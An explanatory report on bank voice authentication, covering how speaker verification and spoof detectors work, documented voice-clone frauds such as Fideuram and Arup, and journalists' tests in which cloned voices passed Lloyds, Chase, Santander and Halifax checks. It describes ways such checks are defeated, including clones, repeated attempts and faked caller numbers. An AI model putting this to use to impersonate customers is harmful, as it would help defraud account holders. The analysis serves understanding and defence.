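# Cloned voices and bank security: attacks on voice recognition and customer authentication

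## How does a bank recognise a customer by voice?

Speaker verification uses software to decide whether a caller's voice matches that of the person they claim to be. During the 2010s many banks built telephone services on it, under names such as Voice ID, so that customers could speak a short phrase instead of recalling a password. Software that copies a person's voice has since become cheap and easy to obtain. The risk this poses to a bank account depends largely on what the bank's software measures and what the bank asks for besides the voice.

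A bank employee who answers a telephone call cannot see the caller's face or passport, and the number on the display is poor evidence of identity because callers can fake it. In *AuthentiCall*, Reaves, Blue and colleagues trace the problem to the telephone network, which cannot prove to either person on a call who the other is. One-time codes help, but the GSMA, the mobile operators' trade association, warns that call-centre checks that use codes or security questions are open to phishing, data breaches and SIM swaps, in which a criminal takes over the customer's phone number.

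The checks are also slow. GSMA puts a typical one at 30 to 90 seconds. According to *Contact Centres Spend £2.4bn Authenticating Customers*, ContactBabel, which researches the call-centre industry, found that the time needed to identify and authenticate a UK caller had risen by 91% since 2010, and that the checks cost over £2.4 billion a year. ContactBabel's 2026 research, quoted in Hodgin's *ID&V*, found that 74% of incoming calls need a check and that human agents carry out 91% of those checks. These figures cover call centres of every kind, and several of the people who publicise them sell products meant to solve the problem. Still, they help explain why a bank would pay for a faster method.

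An identity check has two parts. Identification finds the customer's record, usually from an account or card number. Authentication tests whether the caller is that customer. Anyone who has seen the customer's bank card can give the number, so the account's security depends on authentication.

Security engineers sort proofs of identity into three authentication factors: something the customer knows (a password), something the customer has (a phone or a code generator) and something about the customer's body (a fingerprint or a voice). Combining different factors protects better than combining several proofs of one type, because a thief who has bought a list of passwords still does not have the customer's phone. An account number followed by a voice check counts as a single factor, because the account number is not secret.

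### The trouble with knowledge questions

Before voice checks, banks usually verified telephone customers by asking for something they knew, such as a date of birth, a mother's maiden name or a recent transaction. There was strong evidence against these questions years before most banks replaced them. In 2011 the FFIEC, the joint council of US bank regulators, told institutions in its *Supplement to Authentication in an Internet Banking Environment* to stop relying on basic challenge questions as a primary control. An impostor who knew the customer or used a search engine could often answer them. The guidance was about internet banking, but an impostor can look up a maiden name just as easily before a phone call. The regulators still saw a use for harder-to-guess questions as one layer of security among several.

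Genuine customers often forget the answers to their security questions. *Secrets, Lies, and Account Recovery* (Bonneau, Caron and colleagues, 2015) examined millions of attempts by Google users to recover their accounts and found that 40% of the English-speaking US users could not recall their answers. Codes sent by text message worked more than 80% of the time. Some users had given false answers to make guessing harder, but this backfired because people falsify their answers in predictable ways. People were worst at remembering the most secure answers, such as their first phone number.

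Criminals then obtained many of the answers through data breaches. GAO (2019), the US Congress's audit office, cited the 2017 theft of records from the credit bureau Equifax as a reason to doubt questions drawn from a person's credit history. Security Magazine reported a 2022 analysis by Pindrop, a company that sells voice checks and so has an interest in the result. In each of its three case studies, fraudsters passed the security questions more than 25% of the time. In one, fraudsters passed 92% of the time and genuine customers 46%, so passing was, if anything, evidence that the caller was a criminal. Three cases are too few to show how common such results are.

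### From a recording to a decision

To build a speaker verification system, a developer first trains a model, nowadays a neural network, on recordings of many speakers. The model converts a clip of speech into a fixed-length list of numbers, called an embedding, so that two clips of the same person usually produce similar lists and clips of different people produce dissimilar ones.

The bank then enrols the customer by collecting samples of their voice. According to *Voice ID*, HSBC's help page for UK customers, the customer phones the bank, proves who they are with their existing telephone security number, and says "My voice is my password" up to five times. The bank wants at least three strong recordings. A carer or someone with power of attorney can also enrol on an account they have permission to operate. Customers who have forgotten their security number can still enrol by answering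 an agent's questions, so the voice check has some of the weaknesses of the older checks used to set it up.

The model turns each recording into an embedding, and the system combines these into the voiceprint, the stored numerical summary of the customer's voice. *CBW* (2025), a paper on protecting the data that developers use to train such models, gives the usual recipe, which is a plain average. If f(x) stands for the embedding of a recording x, then for n recordings the voiceprint v is

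v = [f(x₁) + f(x₂) + … + f(xₙ)] / n

On a later call the customer enters an account or card number, which tells the system which voiceprint to fetch, and speaks. The same model produces an embedding of the new speech, and the system computes how similar it is to the voiceprint. A common measure is cosine similarity, which *Enkidu* (2025) defines for two embeddings a and b as

sim(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

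The top line multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the products. Dividing by the bottom line removes the effect of each list's overall size. The score is 1 when the lists point in exactly the same direction and falls as they diverge. The system accepts the caller if the score exceeds a threshold and otherwise refuses. A refusal seldom ends the call. When noise or a bad line prevents a match, HSBC transfers the customer to an agent who asks the security questions that the voice check was meant to replace.

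*The Voiceprint Fallacy* (2026) argues that it is a mistake to compare a voiceprint to a fingerprint, as HSBC does. The bank's help page describes a voice as unique in the same way that a fingerprint is, and says the software checks over 100 physical and behavioural traits. The score comes from one particular model and depends on the conditions in which the speech was produced and recorded. The success of such systems shows that speech carries measurable information about the speaker, but not that each voice has a fixed identifying mark. The objection seems right, and it matters in practice because a cold, a different handset or a noisy street can all change a genuine customer's score. An impostor can also pass without the customer's throat and mouth, if the model places the sound close enough to the stored numbers.

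### Passphrases and passive checks

HSBC's "My voice is my password" is a fixed passphrase. Every customer says it at enrolment and on every call, so the software compares recordings of the same words and can check what was said as well as who said it. In the system that *Text-Dependent Speaker Verification (TdSV) Challenge 2024* (2026) describes, one component scores the phrase, others score the voice, and the system combines the results. Because the phrase never changes, a recording of a customer saying it remains useful to anyone who has it. Kamel, Sood and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems*, note that a bank can reduce this risk by asking the caller to say different words each time.

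A passive check works during ordinary conversation. While a customer tells the agent about a missing card, for example, the software compares their speech with the voiceprint. The customer doesn't have to recite a set phrase, and the check can continue for the whole call. Recognising the speaker is harder, though, because the words aren't known in advance.

Banks can combine a spoken passphrase with passive checks, which run in the background during the call. According to HSBC UK (2019), the bank's system took the passphrase at the start and then kept checking that the same person was on the line. It also compared the caller with a library of known fraudsters' voiceprints. This is a form of speaker identification, which searches for a match among many stored voices, whereas speaker verification compares the caller only with the customer they claim to be. Kamel and colleagues describe another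 common combination, in which banks use passive checks for routine business and a spoken prompt for high-value transactions.

### Whose voice, and is it live?

A voice clone is computer-generated speech made to sound like a particular person. Some systems produce it from written text, and others convert one speaker's voice into another's. A clone can say sentences that the person never spoke, so a changing prompt offers less protection against it than against a recording. Some customers have a legitimate reason to speak through a synthesiser, but HSBC advises them not to enrol, partly because some of these machines use the same voice.

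Developers generally build speaker verification to tell customers from strangers. *t-DCF* (2018), a paper on how to measure voice security, separates three types of attempt: the customer, a stranger speaking normally, and a spoof, meaning a recording or synthetic speech passed off as the customer. Speaker verification has limited or no ability to reject spoofs, because it scores a voice by how closely it resembles the customer's, and a good spoof scores highly.

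A spoof detector is software that judges whether speech is live and human or is recorded or synthetic, regardless of whose voice it sounds like. It cannot authenticate a customer on its own. *Tandem Assessment of Spoofing Countermeasures and Automatic Speaker Verification* (2020) points out that such detectors do not usually distinguish the customer from any other living person. A bank that relies on voice therefore needs both a spoof detector and software that recognises the speaker. Its protection against clones depends on the detector, whose accuracy is contested.

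| Who or what is on the line | Speaker verification | Spoof detector |
|---|---|---|
| The customer, live | Should accept | Should pass as live |
| A stranger speaking normally | Should refuse | Should pass as live |
| A clone or recording of the customer | May well accept | Should flag |

### What the error rates measure

No threshold separates customers from impostors perfectly. The false acceptance rate is the share of impostor attempts that the check lets through, and the false rejection rate is the share of genuine customers' attempts that it refuses. Raising the threshold lowers false acceptances and increases false rejections. The equal error rate is the error rate at the threshold where the two rates are equal. Researchers like it because it summarises a system's accuracy in one number, and *Enkidu* sets its threshold at that point. A bank has little reason to do the same. NIST's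 *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements*, part of the US standards agency's guidelines on digital identity, says that operators usually favour a low rate of false matches, because a genuine user who is refused can try again or prove their identity another way.

In an invented example, a bank's voice check has a false acceptance rate of 1% and a false rejection rate of 3%. Out of 100,000 genuine calls, it sends 3,000 to a fallback check. Out of 100 calls by strangers using their own voices, it accepts one. If the strangers instead use clones that pass half the time, it accepts 50. Impostors then make up about one in 1,900 accepted callers, up from one in 97,000, although neither of the bank's two error rates has changed and genuine customers notice no difference.

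The bank could raise its threshold in response. Raising it to stop strangers speaking normally would turn away few customers, because most of the strangers' scores are well below customers' scores. But if clones' scores overlap heavily with customers' scores, any threshold high enough to stop most clones will also turn away a large share of customers.

A false acceptance rate means little unless we know who the impostors were. The published figure usually describes strangers speaking in their own voices, which NIST calls "zero-effort" attempts, and it does not predict performance against clones. NIST's guidelines for biometric systems require a false match rate of no more than one in 10,000 against zero-effort impostors, and recommend a separate test in which fewer than 7% of deliberate attacks succeed. These figures apply to other biometrics, because the guidelines do not allow voice comparison.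 A system could meet both standards and still admit deliberate attackers several hundred times as often as zero-effort impostors.

Researchers also measure errors on strangers and spoofs separately. *Tandem Assessment of Spoofing Countermeasures and Automatic Speaker Verification* uses the term "spoof false alarm rate" for the share of spoofs that a speaker verification system accepts. *SASV 2022* (2022), which describes a competition for systems meant to withstand spoofs, reports separate equal error rates for strangers, for spoofs, and for the two together. The combined rate is the competition's main score, but it depends on the mix of strangers and spoofs the organisers chose for the test, and the mix among a bank's callers may be quite different.

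### The spread of Voice ID

Banks took up speaker verification well before cloning became a public concern. Opus Research (2016), a firm that follows the market, estimated in November 2014 that organisations of all kinds held over 56 million voiceprints. Financial companies had 41% of the installations and 22% of the people enrolled, or roughly 12 million. Over the next fifteen months, Barclays, Wells Fargo, Manulife, Royal Bank of Canada and India's ICICI Bank introduced new authentication services. Opus Research thought each service could add more than 10 million people.

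HSBC followed on 19 February 2016, when it and first direct, its telephone and online bank, announced voice and fingerprint recognition for up to 15 million UK customers. *HSBC Wants Its Customers to Embrace ‘Biometric Banking’* (Zillman, 2016) quoted the bank's description of a step towards customers "using their bodies as their passwords". First direct's customers got the service first. Far fewer people used it than were eligible. In April 2019 the bank counted 1.6 million active users of Voice ID among about 14.5 million UK customers, or 11%. In March 2020 it reported that it was enrolling 16,000 customers a week, up from 10,000 a year earlier (HSBC UK, 2020). Later that year it put the number of active users at over 2.5 million. By then it had verified just under 30 million calls by voice and extended the service to Hong Kong, Mexico and the United States.

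HSBC promoted Voice ID as both quicker and safer. In 2019 it calculated that customers were saving 8,400 hours a month on password resets and manual checks, and it credited the system with stopping large sums in fraud. On its help page, it told customers that criminals might steal or guess a security number but "can't replicate your voice". That claim was too strong even then. Kamel and colleagues trace the first documented attack on speaker verification, which used a replayed recording, to the 1990s. They date machine-made voices as a practical means of spoofing to the 2010s, when the banks were signing their customers up.

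## What frauds with cloned voices have been documented, and how common are they?

In most of the best-known voice-clone frauds, someone answered the phone, thought they recognised a relative, a boss or a lawyer, and arranged a payment, which the bank carried out as instructed. These frauds did not involve a bank's voice check. They are authorised payment fraud, in which the criminal deceives the account holder, rather than account takeover, in which the criminal deceives the bank by posing as the customer. Even perfect speaker verification would not protect a customer whom a fake minister had persuaded to send a million euros.

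The cases fall into three groups, depending on whether the caller fooled a private customer, a company's employee or a bank's own staff. They also differ in how strong the evidence is that the voice was synthetic. A victim's statement that the voice was perfect shows only that he believed it, and a good mimic, a poor line and a plausible story can produce the same belief.

### Private customers and their families

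The best-known fraud using cloned voices is the fake family emergency. *When your voice is no longer proof* (Seth, 2026), a newspaper column, describes a case in Kolkata. A 67-year-old man took a call from someone who sounded exactly like an acquaintance called Ajoy. The caller said a relative was in a private hospital and needed money urgently. The man sent 95,990 rupees (roughly $1,000) in less than an hour, then contacted the real Ajoy and learned that he had not called.

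Seth presents the call as voice cloning, but he cites no police finding, and nothing he reports rules out an ordinary impersonator. He doesn't mention any money being recovered. Nobody is likely to find out whether the voice was cloned, because few people record a surprise call from a friend, and even with a recording, the loss would probably be too small to justify the expense of an audio analysis.

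In early 2025, fraudsters used the voice of Guido Crosetto, Italy's defence minister, to make a similar appeal to much richer people. Their targets included the designer Giorgio Armani, Patrizio Bertelli of Prada, the former Inter Milan owner Massimo Moratti and the chairman of Pirelli. According to the AI Incident Database's *Italian tycoons targeted by fake defence minister in alleged AI fraud* (2025), a copy of a Financial Times report, people posing as Crosetto's staff first made several rounds of calls from what looked like the staff's real numbers. Then a caller who seemed to be the minister said he needed money to ransom Italian journalists held in the Middle East. He said the ministry could not pay, but the Bank of Italy would reimburse whoever did. The hostages did not exist, but the story resembled recent news. Weeks earlier, the government had negotiated the release of an Italian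 journalist, Cecilia Sala, from a prison in Tehran.

Many of the targets were immediately suspicious. Four had filed complaints by mid-February, and only Moratti had paid, according to ANSA's *Two probed over Crosetto fraud case*. Two foreign nationals were under investigation at that stage, and investigators believed other victims might have paid. Investigators found Moratti's money, nearly €1 million, in a Dutch account and froze it. Prosecutors later returned almost all of it, according to il Giornale's *La voce clonata che ha ingannato Fideuram* (2026).

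The case is better documented than most reported voice-cloning frauds. The victim is named, the minister described the fraud in public and the money was found. The evidence about the voice is weaker. Officials spoke to the Financial Times of the "apparent" use of AI, and one at the defence ministry said that the minister's voice "was played back". That could describe clips prepared in advance, or even edited recordings, as easily as a clone that answers questions live.

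It is also unclear how much the cloned voice helped the fraudsters. The same Financial Times report describes a French fraud from a decade earlier, in which a man claiming to be the defence minister, Jean-Yves Le Drian, asked for money for secret operations, including the release of hostages. His gang approached more than 150 corporate chiefs, heads of state, ambassadors and religious leaders. Most were suspicious, but the gang still raised $85 million, nearly $20 million of it from the Aga Khan. A court convicted the ringleader in 2020. The Italian fraud, which used AI, is only known to have taken about €1 million, which the fraudsters later lost.

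### Company employees

Many people first learned of voice-cloning fraud from a small case in 2019. The head of a British energy firm took a call from someone he thought was the chief executive of its German parent company. He recognised the slight German accent and the melody of the voice, and sent €220,000 to an account in Hungary. The money then moved to Mexico and elsewhere. The Wall Street Journal got the story from the firm's insurer, Euler Hermes, which did not name him or either company. The claim that software produced the voice therefore rests on the insurer's account of what he remembered hearing.

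A far bigger loss, $35 million, followed in January 2020. The case is known from a US court filing, made because investigators in the United Arab Emirates wanted help tracing part of the money through American accounts. According to the filing, the man who took the fraudulent call was a branch manager of the company that lost the money. Retellings usually describe him instead as a bank manager in the Gulf who approved the transfers after hearing a director's familiar voice. Forbes, which brought the filing to light in 2021, places the branch in Hong Kong and the parent company in Japan. The caller sounded like the parent company's director, and emails about an acquisition and a lawyer backed him up. Emirati investigators believed the gang had used voice-cloning technology.

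So the supposed bank manager was a company employee obeying head office. No bank in the case was trying to identify a caller, although people have often cited it as evidence that a cloned voice can fool a bank.

The story of Arup, a British engineering firm, has similarly changed in retelling. Il Post's *La truffa da 36 milioni alla banca Fideuram* (2026) describes the victim as a major financial institution in Hong Kong. In early 2024 an employee in Arup's Hong Kong office received a message about a confidential transaction and found it suspicious. The employee then joined a video conference with fake versions of the chief financial officer and other colleagues. The fake officer confirmed the request, which removed the employee's doubts, and the employee sent HK$200 million (about $25 million). The faces were presumably as persuasive as the voices. Hong Kong police described the fraud that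 February, and in May Arup confirmed that it was the victim and that the criminals had used fake voices and images. This is one of the best-supported cases because both the police and a named company have given accounts of it.

Ferrari lost nothing in a similar attempt in July 2024. *Ferrari exec foils deepfake attempt by asking the scammer a question* (Lepido, 2024) describes WhatsApp messages sent to an executive in the name of the chief executive, Benedetto Vigna. The messages came from an unfamiliar number and were about a secret acquisition. In the phone call that followed, the voice had Vigna's southern Italian accent, but the executive noticed a faintly mechanical intonation. He said he needed to identify the caller and asked for the title of the book Vigna had recommended a few days before, and the caller hung up. Bloomberg's reporters saw the messages, but the account of the call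 comes from people who asked for anonymity. Ferrari declined to comment.

The largest set of allegations comes from New York, where federal prosecutors unsealed an indictment of three men on 5 November 2026. Prosecutors accuse them of using "super intelligence", the US government's current term for AI, to defraud companies around the world, and put the losses at more than $129 million. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Foreign Nationals Arrested And Charged With Scheme To Use Super Intelligence* (2026), the men were arrested in Spain and the United Kingdom between June and September, and extradition requests are pending.

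ABC News' *Trio used AI to impersonate corporate execs* (2026) describes the alleged scheme, which ran from July 2024 to February 2026. The men contacted employees about a confidential transaction, using AI to imitate the chief executive's voice or image. The fake executive then referred the employee to lawyers at a large international firm, whom the men also impersonated. The listed victims include a British financial technology company ($11.6 million), a pet food company in Florida ($5.2 million), hospital systems in Missouri and California, a mutual fund company in Massachusetts and a bank in Rhode Island ($2.7 million). Those six account for about $32 million, a quarter of the total.

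One attempt failed in October 2024, according to Israelinfo's *Дипфейк на 130 миллионов долларов*, a Russian-language report that draws on the Israeli press. An employee of a New York investment firm had already approved a payment of $2.85 million, but the firm's operations staff blocked it, and the failed attempt gave investigators their first lead. According to the same report, one of the accused played the London lawyers himself, working from a handwritten script. No court has tested any of this yet, but if he did, some of the voices in this case were not cloned, and it is hard to say what share of the $129 million depended on software.

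### Banks' own staff

Fideuram, the private banking arm of Italy's biggest lender, Intesa Sanpaolo, suffered the largest single loss in these cases when about €95 million ($108 million) left the bank in February 2026. The newspaper Corriere della Sera broke the story on 25 September, and two people familiar with the matter gave Reuters the same outline (*AI messaging scam costs Italy's top bank Intesa millions, sources say*, 2026). *Stealing 100 million with a Whatsapp* (Williams, 2026) summarises a Milan court's seizure decree, which gives further detail.

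On 23 February Paolo Molesini, then Fideuram's chairman, received a WhatsApp message from someone calling himself Carlo Messina, the chief executive of Intesa. It did not come from the number that Molesini had for Messina, but the tone was familiar. The sender claimed that Intesa was about to buy a foreign bank, that the deal was urgent and secret, and that the payments had to go through Fideuram. Fideuram, which manages some €450 billion, could pay a sum close to €100 million.

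Molesini then took a call from a man he believed to be Paolo Nastasi, managing partner of the law firm A&O Shearman in Italy. He knew Nastasi personally and recognised the way he spoke, but Nastasi had no part in the call. The impostor asked Molesini to sign a confidentiality agreement and sent a power of attorney that seemed to come from Intesa's management, with eleven payment instructions on the law firm's letterhead. Dario Tramarin, Fideuram's head of finance and treasury, had also received a WhatsApp message in a chief executive's name, telling him to expect an urgent and confidential request from Molesini. When the request arrived, Tramarin took it as confirmation.

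The first payment, €4.98 million, went the same day to a Portuguese company's account at Banco BPI. Six more went to other Portuguese companies on 24 February. On 25 February, four payments totalling €42.565 million went to a company called Goldspring, at the Bank of China in Hong Kong. The payments came to €95.18 million in all. According to Williams, Banco BPI warned Fideuram that day that the transactions looked suspicious, but Reuters and il Giornale credit Fideuram's own controls with spotting them.

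The Hong Kong money was recovered in full. The authorities froze another €13.1 million that was still at Banco BPI, and about €39.5 million is missing. By these figures, all the missing money went to the Portuguese companies in the payments made a day or two before the alarm. Investigators traced it through foreign accounts and payment firms to cryptocurrency platforms. Press reports put the missing money at €36 million, and Reuters's sources put recoveries at roughly €53 million, which would leave about €6 million of the original €95 million unexplained. Williams's figures, which come from the decree, add up and are probably more accurate.

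Molesini resigned on 12 March, citing personal reasons, and is not under investigation. Milan prosecutors have identified one suspect, a 48-year-old Israeli citizen. Williams reports that they found him by tracing at least $4,260 of the converted money to an online casino account in his name, but have not yet established whether he controlled the account. The method closely resembles the one in the New York indictment, which covers a period ending in the same month. However, ABC News does not mention Fideuram among the victims, and none of the three men charged in New York is 48.

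A court document supports the sums and dates in the Fideuram case, but the evidence that the voice was cloned is weaker. It comes from two unnamed Reuters sources and a reconstruction by Corriere della Sera, which Il Post and il Giornale both follow. These reports cite no recording of the call and no forensic analysis, and Intesa and Fideuram declined to comment. Molesini knew the lawyer well, which makes a clone more likely, since a casual mimic would have struggled. But the fraudsters also had forged papers, convincing emails and a second executive whom they had prepared in advance, so Molesini might have gone ahead even with a weaker imitation.

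Two smaller cases surfaced the next day. According to il Giornale's *Con Whatsapp e l'IA truffate tre banche* (2026), Milan prosecutors are also investigating how a manager at another bank came to authorise about €24 million of transactions in May. The money moved between Spain, Singapore, Hong Kong and Bahrain, and the authorities recovered part of it in Barcelona. A smaller bank lost about €2 million, some of which turned up in Croatia. Both inquiries centre on cloned voices, and prosecutors have not so far connected either with Fideuram.

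In all these cases the bank was a victim in the same way as Arup, as a company whose staff could move its money. The fraudsters called executives and managers directly and posed as their superiors or advisers. Apart from attacks on automated voice checks, none of the cases shows a bank employee mistaking a cloned voice for a real customer's.

| Case | Who believed the voice | Amount | Recovered or frozen | Grounds for calling the voice synthetic |
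|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK energy firm, 2019 | Head of the firm | €220,000 | None reported | Its insurer's account |
| Company branch, 2020 | Branch manager | $35 million | Not reported | Emirati investigators, in a US court filing |
| Arup, 2024 | Employee in Hong Kong | HK$200 million | None reported | Police and the company |
| Ferrari, 2024 | No one for long | Nothing | – | Unnamed sources |
| New York indictment, 2024–26 | Employees of many companies | Over $129 million | Not reported | Prosecutors' allegations |
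| Crosetto calls, 2025 | Massimo Moratti | Nearly €1 million | Almost all | Officials, who speak of "apparent" AI |
| Fideuram, 2026 | The bank's chairman | €95.18 million | About €55.7 million | Unnamed sources and press reports |
| Two other Italian banks | Bank staff | €24 million and €2 million | Part of each | Press reports of criminal inquiries |
| Kolkata call, 2026 | A 67-year-old man | 95,990 rupees | None reported | A newspaper column |

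### What the official totals count

In the cases above, losses attributed to cloned voices since the start of 2024 total roughly $290 million before recoveries. The New York indictment and Fideuram account for about four fifths of that. The total includes only cases that have become public, and companies have good reasons to keep such losses quiet. Fideuram's loss took seven months to reach the newspapers, and when Molesini resigned, the bank cited only his personal reasons. Arup's name came out three months after the police had described the fraud. A family that loses $1,000 may never tell anyone else.

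Official fraud statistics draw on hundreds of thousands of complaints, but their categories don't separate frauds that use a cloned voice from the same frauds by an ordinary impersonator. The US Federal Trade Commission's category of impostor scams includes criminals posing as grandsons, tax officials and technical support. UK Finance, the British banks' trade association, divides authorised payment fraud by the story the criminal told, such as a romance, an investment or an order from the chief executive. The European Banking Authority groups fraud by payment method and by whether the criminal manipulated the payer. A fraud with a cloned voice could fall under several of these headings.

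The FBI has come closest to measuring how common these frauds are. In its report on 2025, it counted about 22,000 complaints with some connection to AI, with losses near $900 million out of a total of almost $21 billion. But the count includes fake investment videos and machine-written messages as well as voices, and it depends on what victims noticed and chose to report. It misses clones that victims never suspected, and it may include calls from good actors that victims took for clones because they had read about them.

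Seth notes that India has no separate national figure for voice-cloning fraud either. Its total for all cyber-fraud in 2025 was 2.8 million complaints, with losses of 225 billion rupees. Seth gives this total to show the scale of the problem, as articles on voice cloning commonly do, but readers can't tell from it what share of the fraud involved cloned voices.

Better reporting forms would help only a little. To record a fraud as voice cloning, a bank or police officer needs some reason to believe the voice was synthetic, and in authorised payment fraud they usually have nothing to examine. The criminal calls the victim's own phone, so the bank doesn't hear the call and sees only an instruction from its customer.

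### Growth rates and projections

Companies that sell fraud detection publish figures for synthetic voices. One of them, Pindrop, reported that deepfake attempts rose by more than 1,300% in 2024. That figure counts all attempts, including any that caused no loss. A rise of 1,300% is a fourteenfold increase, which could be from 2 attempts to 28 or from 2,000 to 28,000, so we can't tell from the percentage how common the attacks are without the starting number. Part of the rise may also have come from Pindrop signing up more clients or improving its software to catch attempts it used to miss.

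False alarms can also inflate counts of cloned voices when clones are rare. Suppose a spoof detector checks a million calls, of which 100 are clones, and wrongly flags 1% of the genuine ones. It will flag about 10,000 calls as synthetic, and at least 99% of those will be genuine. Vendors can reduce this error by having staff review the flagged calls, but the headline percentage alone doesn't show whether they did.

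Consultancies' projections have a different weakness. In the best known, Deloitte suggested in 2024 that generative AI could push fraud losses in the United States from $12.3 billion in 2023 to $40 billion by 2027. The starting figure is close to the total losses that Americans reported to the FBI for internet crime of all kinds in 2023, most of which had no known connection to AI. The projection is therefore a guess about how fast fraud as a whole will grow once criminals have the new tools, and nobody could work out from it how much criminals now steal with cloned voices.

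Some publications also repeat totals for all fraud as totals for AI fraud. The OECD's *AI-Driven Payment Fraud Causes Major Financial Losses in Europe* attributes nearly €1.2 billion of European payment fraud in 2024 to AI-powered schemes, including deepfake voices. It is an entry in a monitor that uses software to summarise news about AI incidents, and it carries a warning that it does not represent the OECD's official views. The entry's explanation, also written by software, is that the source article mentioned fraudsters using AI and gave a figure for losses. The entry does not break down the €1.2 billion, so readers cannot tell how much of it involved AI, let alone cloned voices.

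## Have cloned voices got past real banks' voice checks?

Cloned voices have passed the voice checks of at least four banks: Lloyds, Chase, Santander and Halifax. Each time, the caller was a journalist testing their own account with a copy of their own voice. There is much less evidence that criminals have done the same. The clearest evidence comes from a vendor that admitted one attack succeeded in late 2022 but did not name the bank.

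The table lists the main tests journalists published between 2017 and 2025. The HSBC test used a human mimic, and in the 2025 test the clone spoke to a bank employee, so neither shows a clone getting past speaker verification.

| Institution and date | Voice on the line | What else the caller gave | What the caller could then see or do | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HSBC, May 2017 | The customer's twin | Account details, date of birth | See balances and recent transactions; the system offered transfers between accounts | Would review the system's sensitivity; Voice ID had reduced fraud |
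| Lloyds, February 2023 | Clone | Date of birth | See balances, recent transactions and transfers | Had seen no fraud with a synthetic voice |
| Centrelink (Australian government), March 2023 | Clone | Other personal details | Enter the account | The software's vendor cited its accuracy figures |
| Chase, April 2023 | Clone | Name and address | Reach an employee | Transactions need further information |
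| Santander, November 2024 | Clone | A call from the registered phone | Get through to telephone banking | Had seen no fraud from Voice ID |
| Halifax, November 2024 | Clone | A call from the registered phone | Get through to telephone banking | Voice ID is optional and one of several layers |
| Unnamed US bank, 2025 | Clone, speaking to an employee | Debit card number, part of a Social Security number | Learn the balance; the bank refused changes to the PIN and email address | None reported |

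### From a twin to a clone

Just over a year after HSBC introduced Voice ID, BBC Click reporter Dan Simmons opened an account and enrolled his voice. His non-identical twin, Joe, then phoned the bank and imitated him saying the passphrase. According to the BBC, the system refused Joe seven times and let him in on the eighth attempt. Joe could not withdraw money, but he could see Dan's balance and transactions.

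HSBC answered that twins have similar voiceprints, that Voice ID had cut fraud significantly, and that it was more secure than PINs and passwords. It promised to look at making the system more sensitive but would not say how secure it had been until then. The point about twins was fair in 2017, since few customers have a twin who would try to steal from them. Cloning software has since made it possible for people unrelated to a customer to imitate their voice closely.

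The number of attempts Voice ID allowed was at least as worrying as the likeness. In a separate test, a Click researcher deliberately failed the check 20 times in 12 minutes and was still allowed another try. Vladimiro Sassone, a professor of cyber-security at the University of Southampton, told the BBC that a system should be able to decide after two attempts, and should alert the bank and the customer if anyone keeps trying.

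An impostor's chance of getting in rises with the number of attempts allowed. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a check stops a particular impostor nine times out of ten and that each attempt is independent. The impostor would get in 19% of the time with two attempts, 57% with eight and 88% with 20. These figures are only a rough guide, because the same voice on the same line tends to get similar scores, so real attempts aren't independent. But a false acceptance rate per attempt is a poor measure of security unless the bank also limits the attempts.

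The first well-known test with a cloned voice came in February 2023. Vice's *How I Broke Into a Bank Account With an AI-Generated Voice* describes how the reporter Joseph Cox called Lloyds about his own account. The automated system asked for his date of birth and then for the passphrase. It rejected the clone several times before accepting it, and Cox could then see his balances and recent transactions and transfers. Asking for the date of birth added little protection because data breaches and brokers have made most people's birth dates easy to find, as Vice notes.

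Lloyds said that Voice ID was optional and more secure than knowledge questions. It knew about synthetic voices and was introducing countermeasures, but had not seen anyone use one to defraud its customers. The bank thought criminals found other methods more attractive, and credited Voice ID with a significant fall in telephone banking fraud.

Guardian Australia repeated the experiment a month later on Centrelink, the Australian government's welfare payments service, whose voice check did the same job as a bank's. A caller with a voiceprint doesn't need a PIN or answers to security questions, according to the Australian Government Architecture's *Services Australia voice biometric solution*. But YourLifeChoices' *Major security threat in government voice recognition* reports that the agency used the voiceprint alongside other personal details. The clone got the reporter into his account,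 though the newspaper did not reveal how many attempts he needed, according to Biometric Update's *AI tools make layering technologies a requirement for voice authentication*.

Services Australia, the agency that runs Centrelink, advertised "liveness detection", a form of spoof detector, as part of its system. If it was switched on during this test, the clone got past it as well as the speaker verification. Nuance, the Microsoft subsidiary that supplied the software, referred the newspaper to a blog post claiming 86% to 99% accuracy at detecting synthetic voices. If accuracy here means the share of synthetic voices caught, the system would miss between one in 100 and one in seven. One success by a journalist is consistent with any figure in that range.

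*I Cloned Myself With AI. She Fooled My Bank and My Family* (Stern, 2023) compared a voice clone with a human impression, which the other tests did not do. Joanna Stern, then a technology columnist at the Wall Street Journal, called the customer service line for her Chase credit card and used the clone to answer when the automated system asked for her name and address. The system recognised the voice as hers and put the call through to an employee. When an intern called and did his best impression of her, the system asked for further verification. So the check was telling Stern from other people, as intended, but it still accepted the clone. Each was tried only once, and the intern's impression may not have been a hard test.

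Stern did not get as far as Cox. A Chase spokeswoman said the bank uses voice along with other tools, and that customers must provide more information before completing a transaction. Stern did not try to make a transaction, so she did not test this claim.

In November 2024 Shari Vahl of the BBC consumer programme *You and Yours* tried a clone of her voice on Santander and Halifax. She reports in *Cloned customer voice beats bank security checks* that both banks accepted the clone's version of the passphrase, and that it worked again when she tried later from home. She mentions no failures, whereas Cox had several.

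Vahl called from her registered phone number, and Santander's system mentioned this before asking for her voice. She concluded that a criminal would need to steal the customer's phone and keep it unlocked, which she thought possible for a street thief. But callers can fake the displayed number, so the protection depends on whether the bank can tell where a call comes from. Neither bank addressed this in its reply.

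She stopped when Santander's system asked the reason for her call, but the information available at that stage is useful to fraudsters. You and Yours had recently heard from a woman who believed a caller was from her bank because he knew about her transactions. A criminal who can view an account but not move money from it may still profit by phoning the customer and persuading them to make a payment. The bank would probably record the loss as authorised payment fraud and might never connect it with the criminal's earlier call to the bank.

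Santander said it had "not seen any fraud as a result of the use of voice ID" and was confident that the service was more secure than knowledge questions. It said Voice ID was one part of its security and that other checks depend on what the customer wants to do. Halifax gave nearly word for word the reply that Lloyds, which belongs to the same group, had given Vice 21 months earlier.

Banks like to compare Voice ID with knowledge questions, which are a weak check because genuine customers forget the answers and criminals buy them. Voice ID could easily be better than those questions and still accept a good clone. Vice itself thought most customers were probably better off with Voice ID if it protected them against more common frauds such as phishing, with the possible exception of public figures, whose voices anyone can find.

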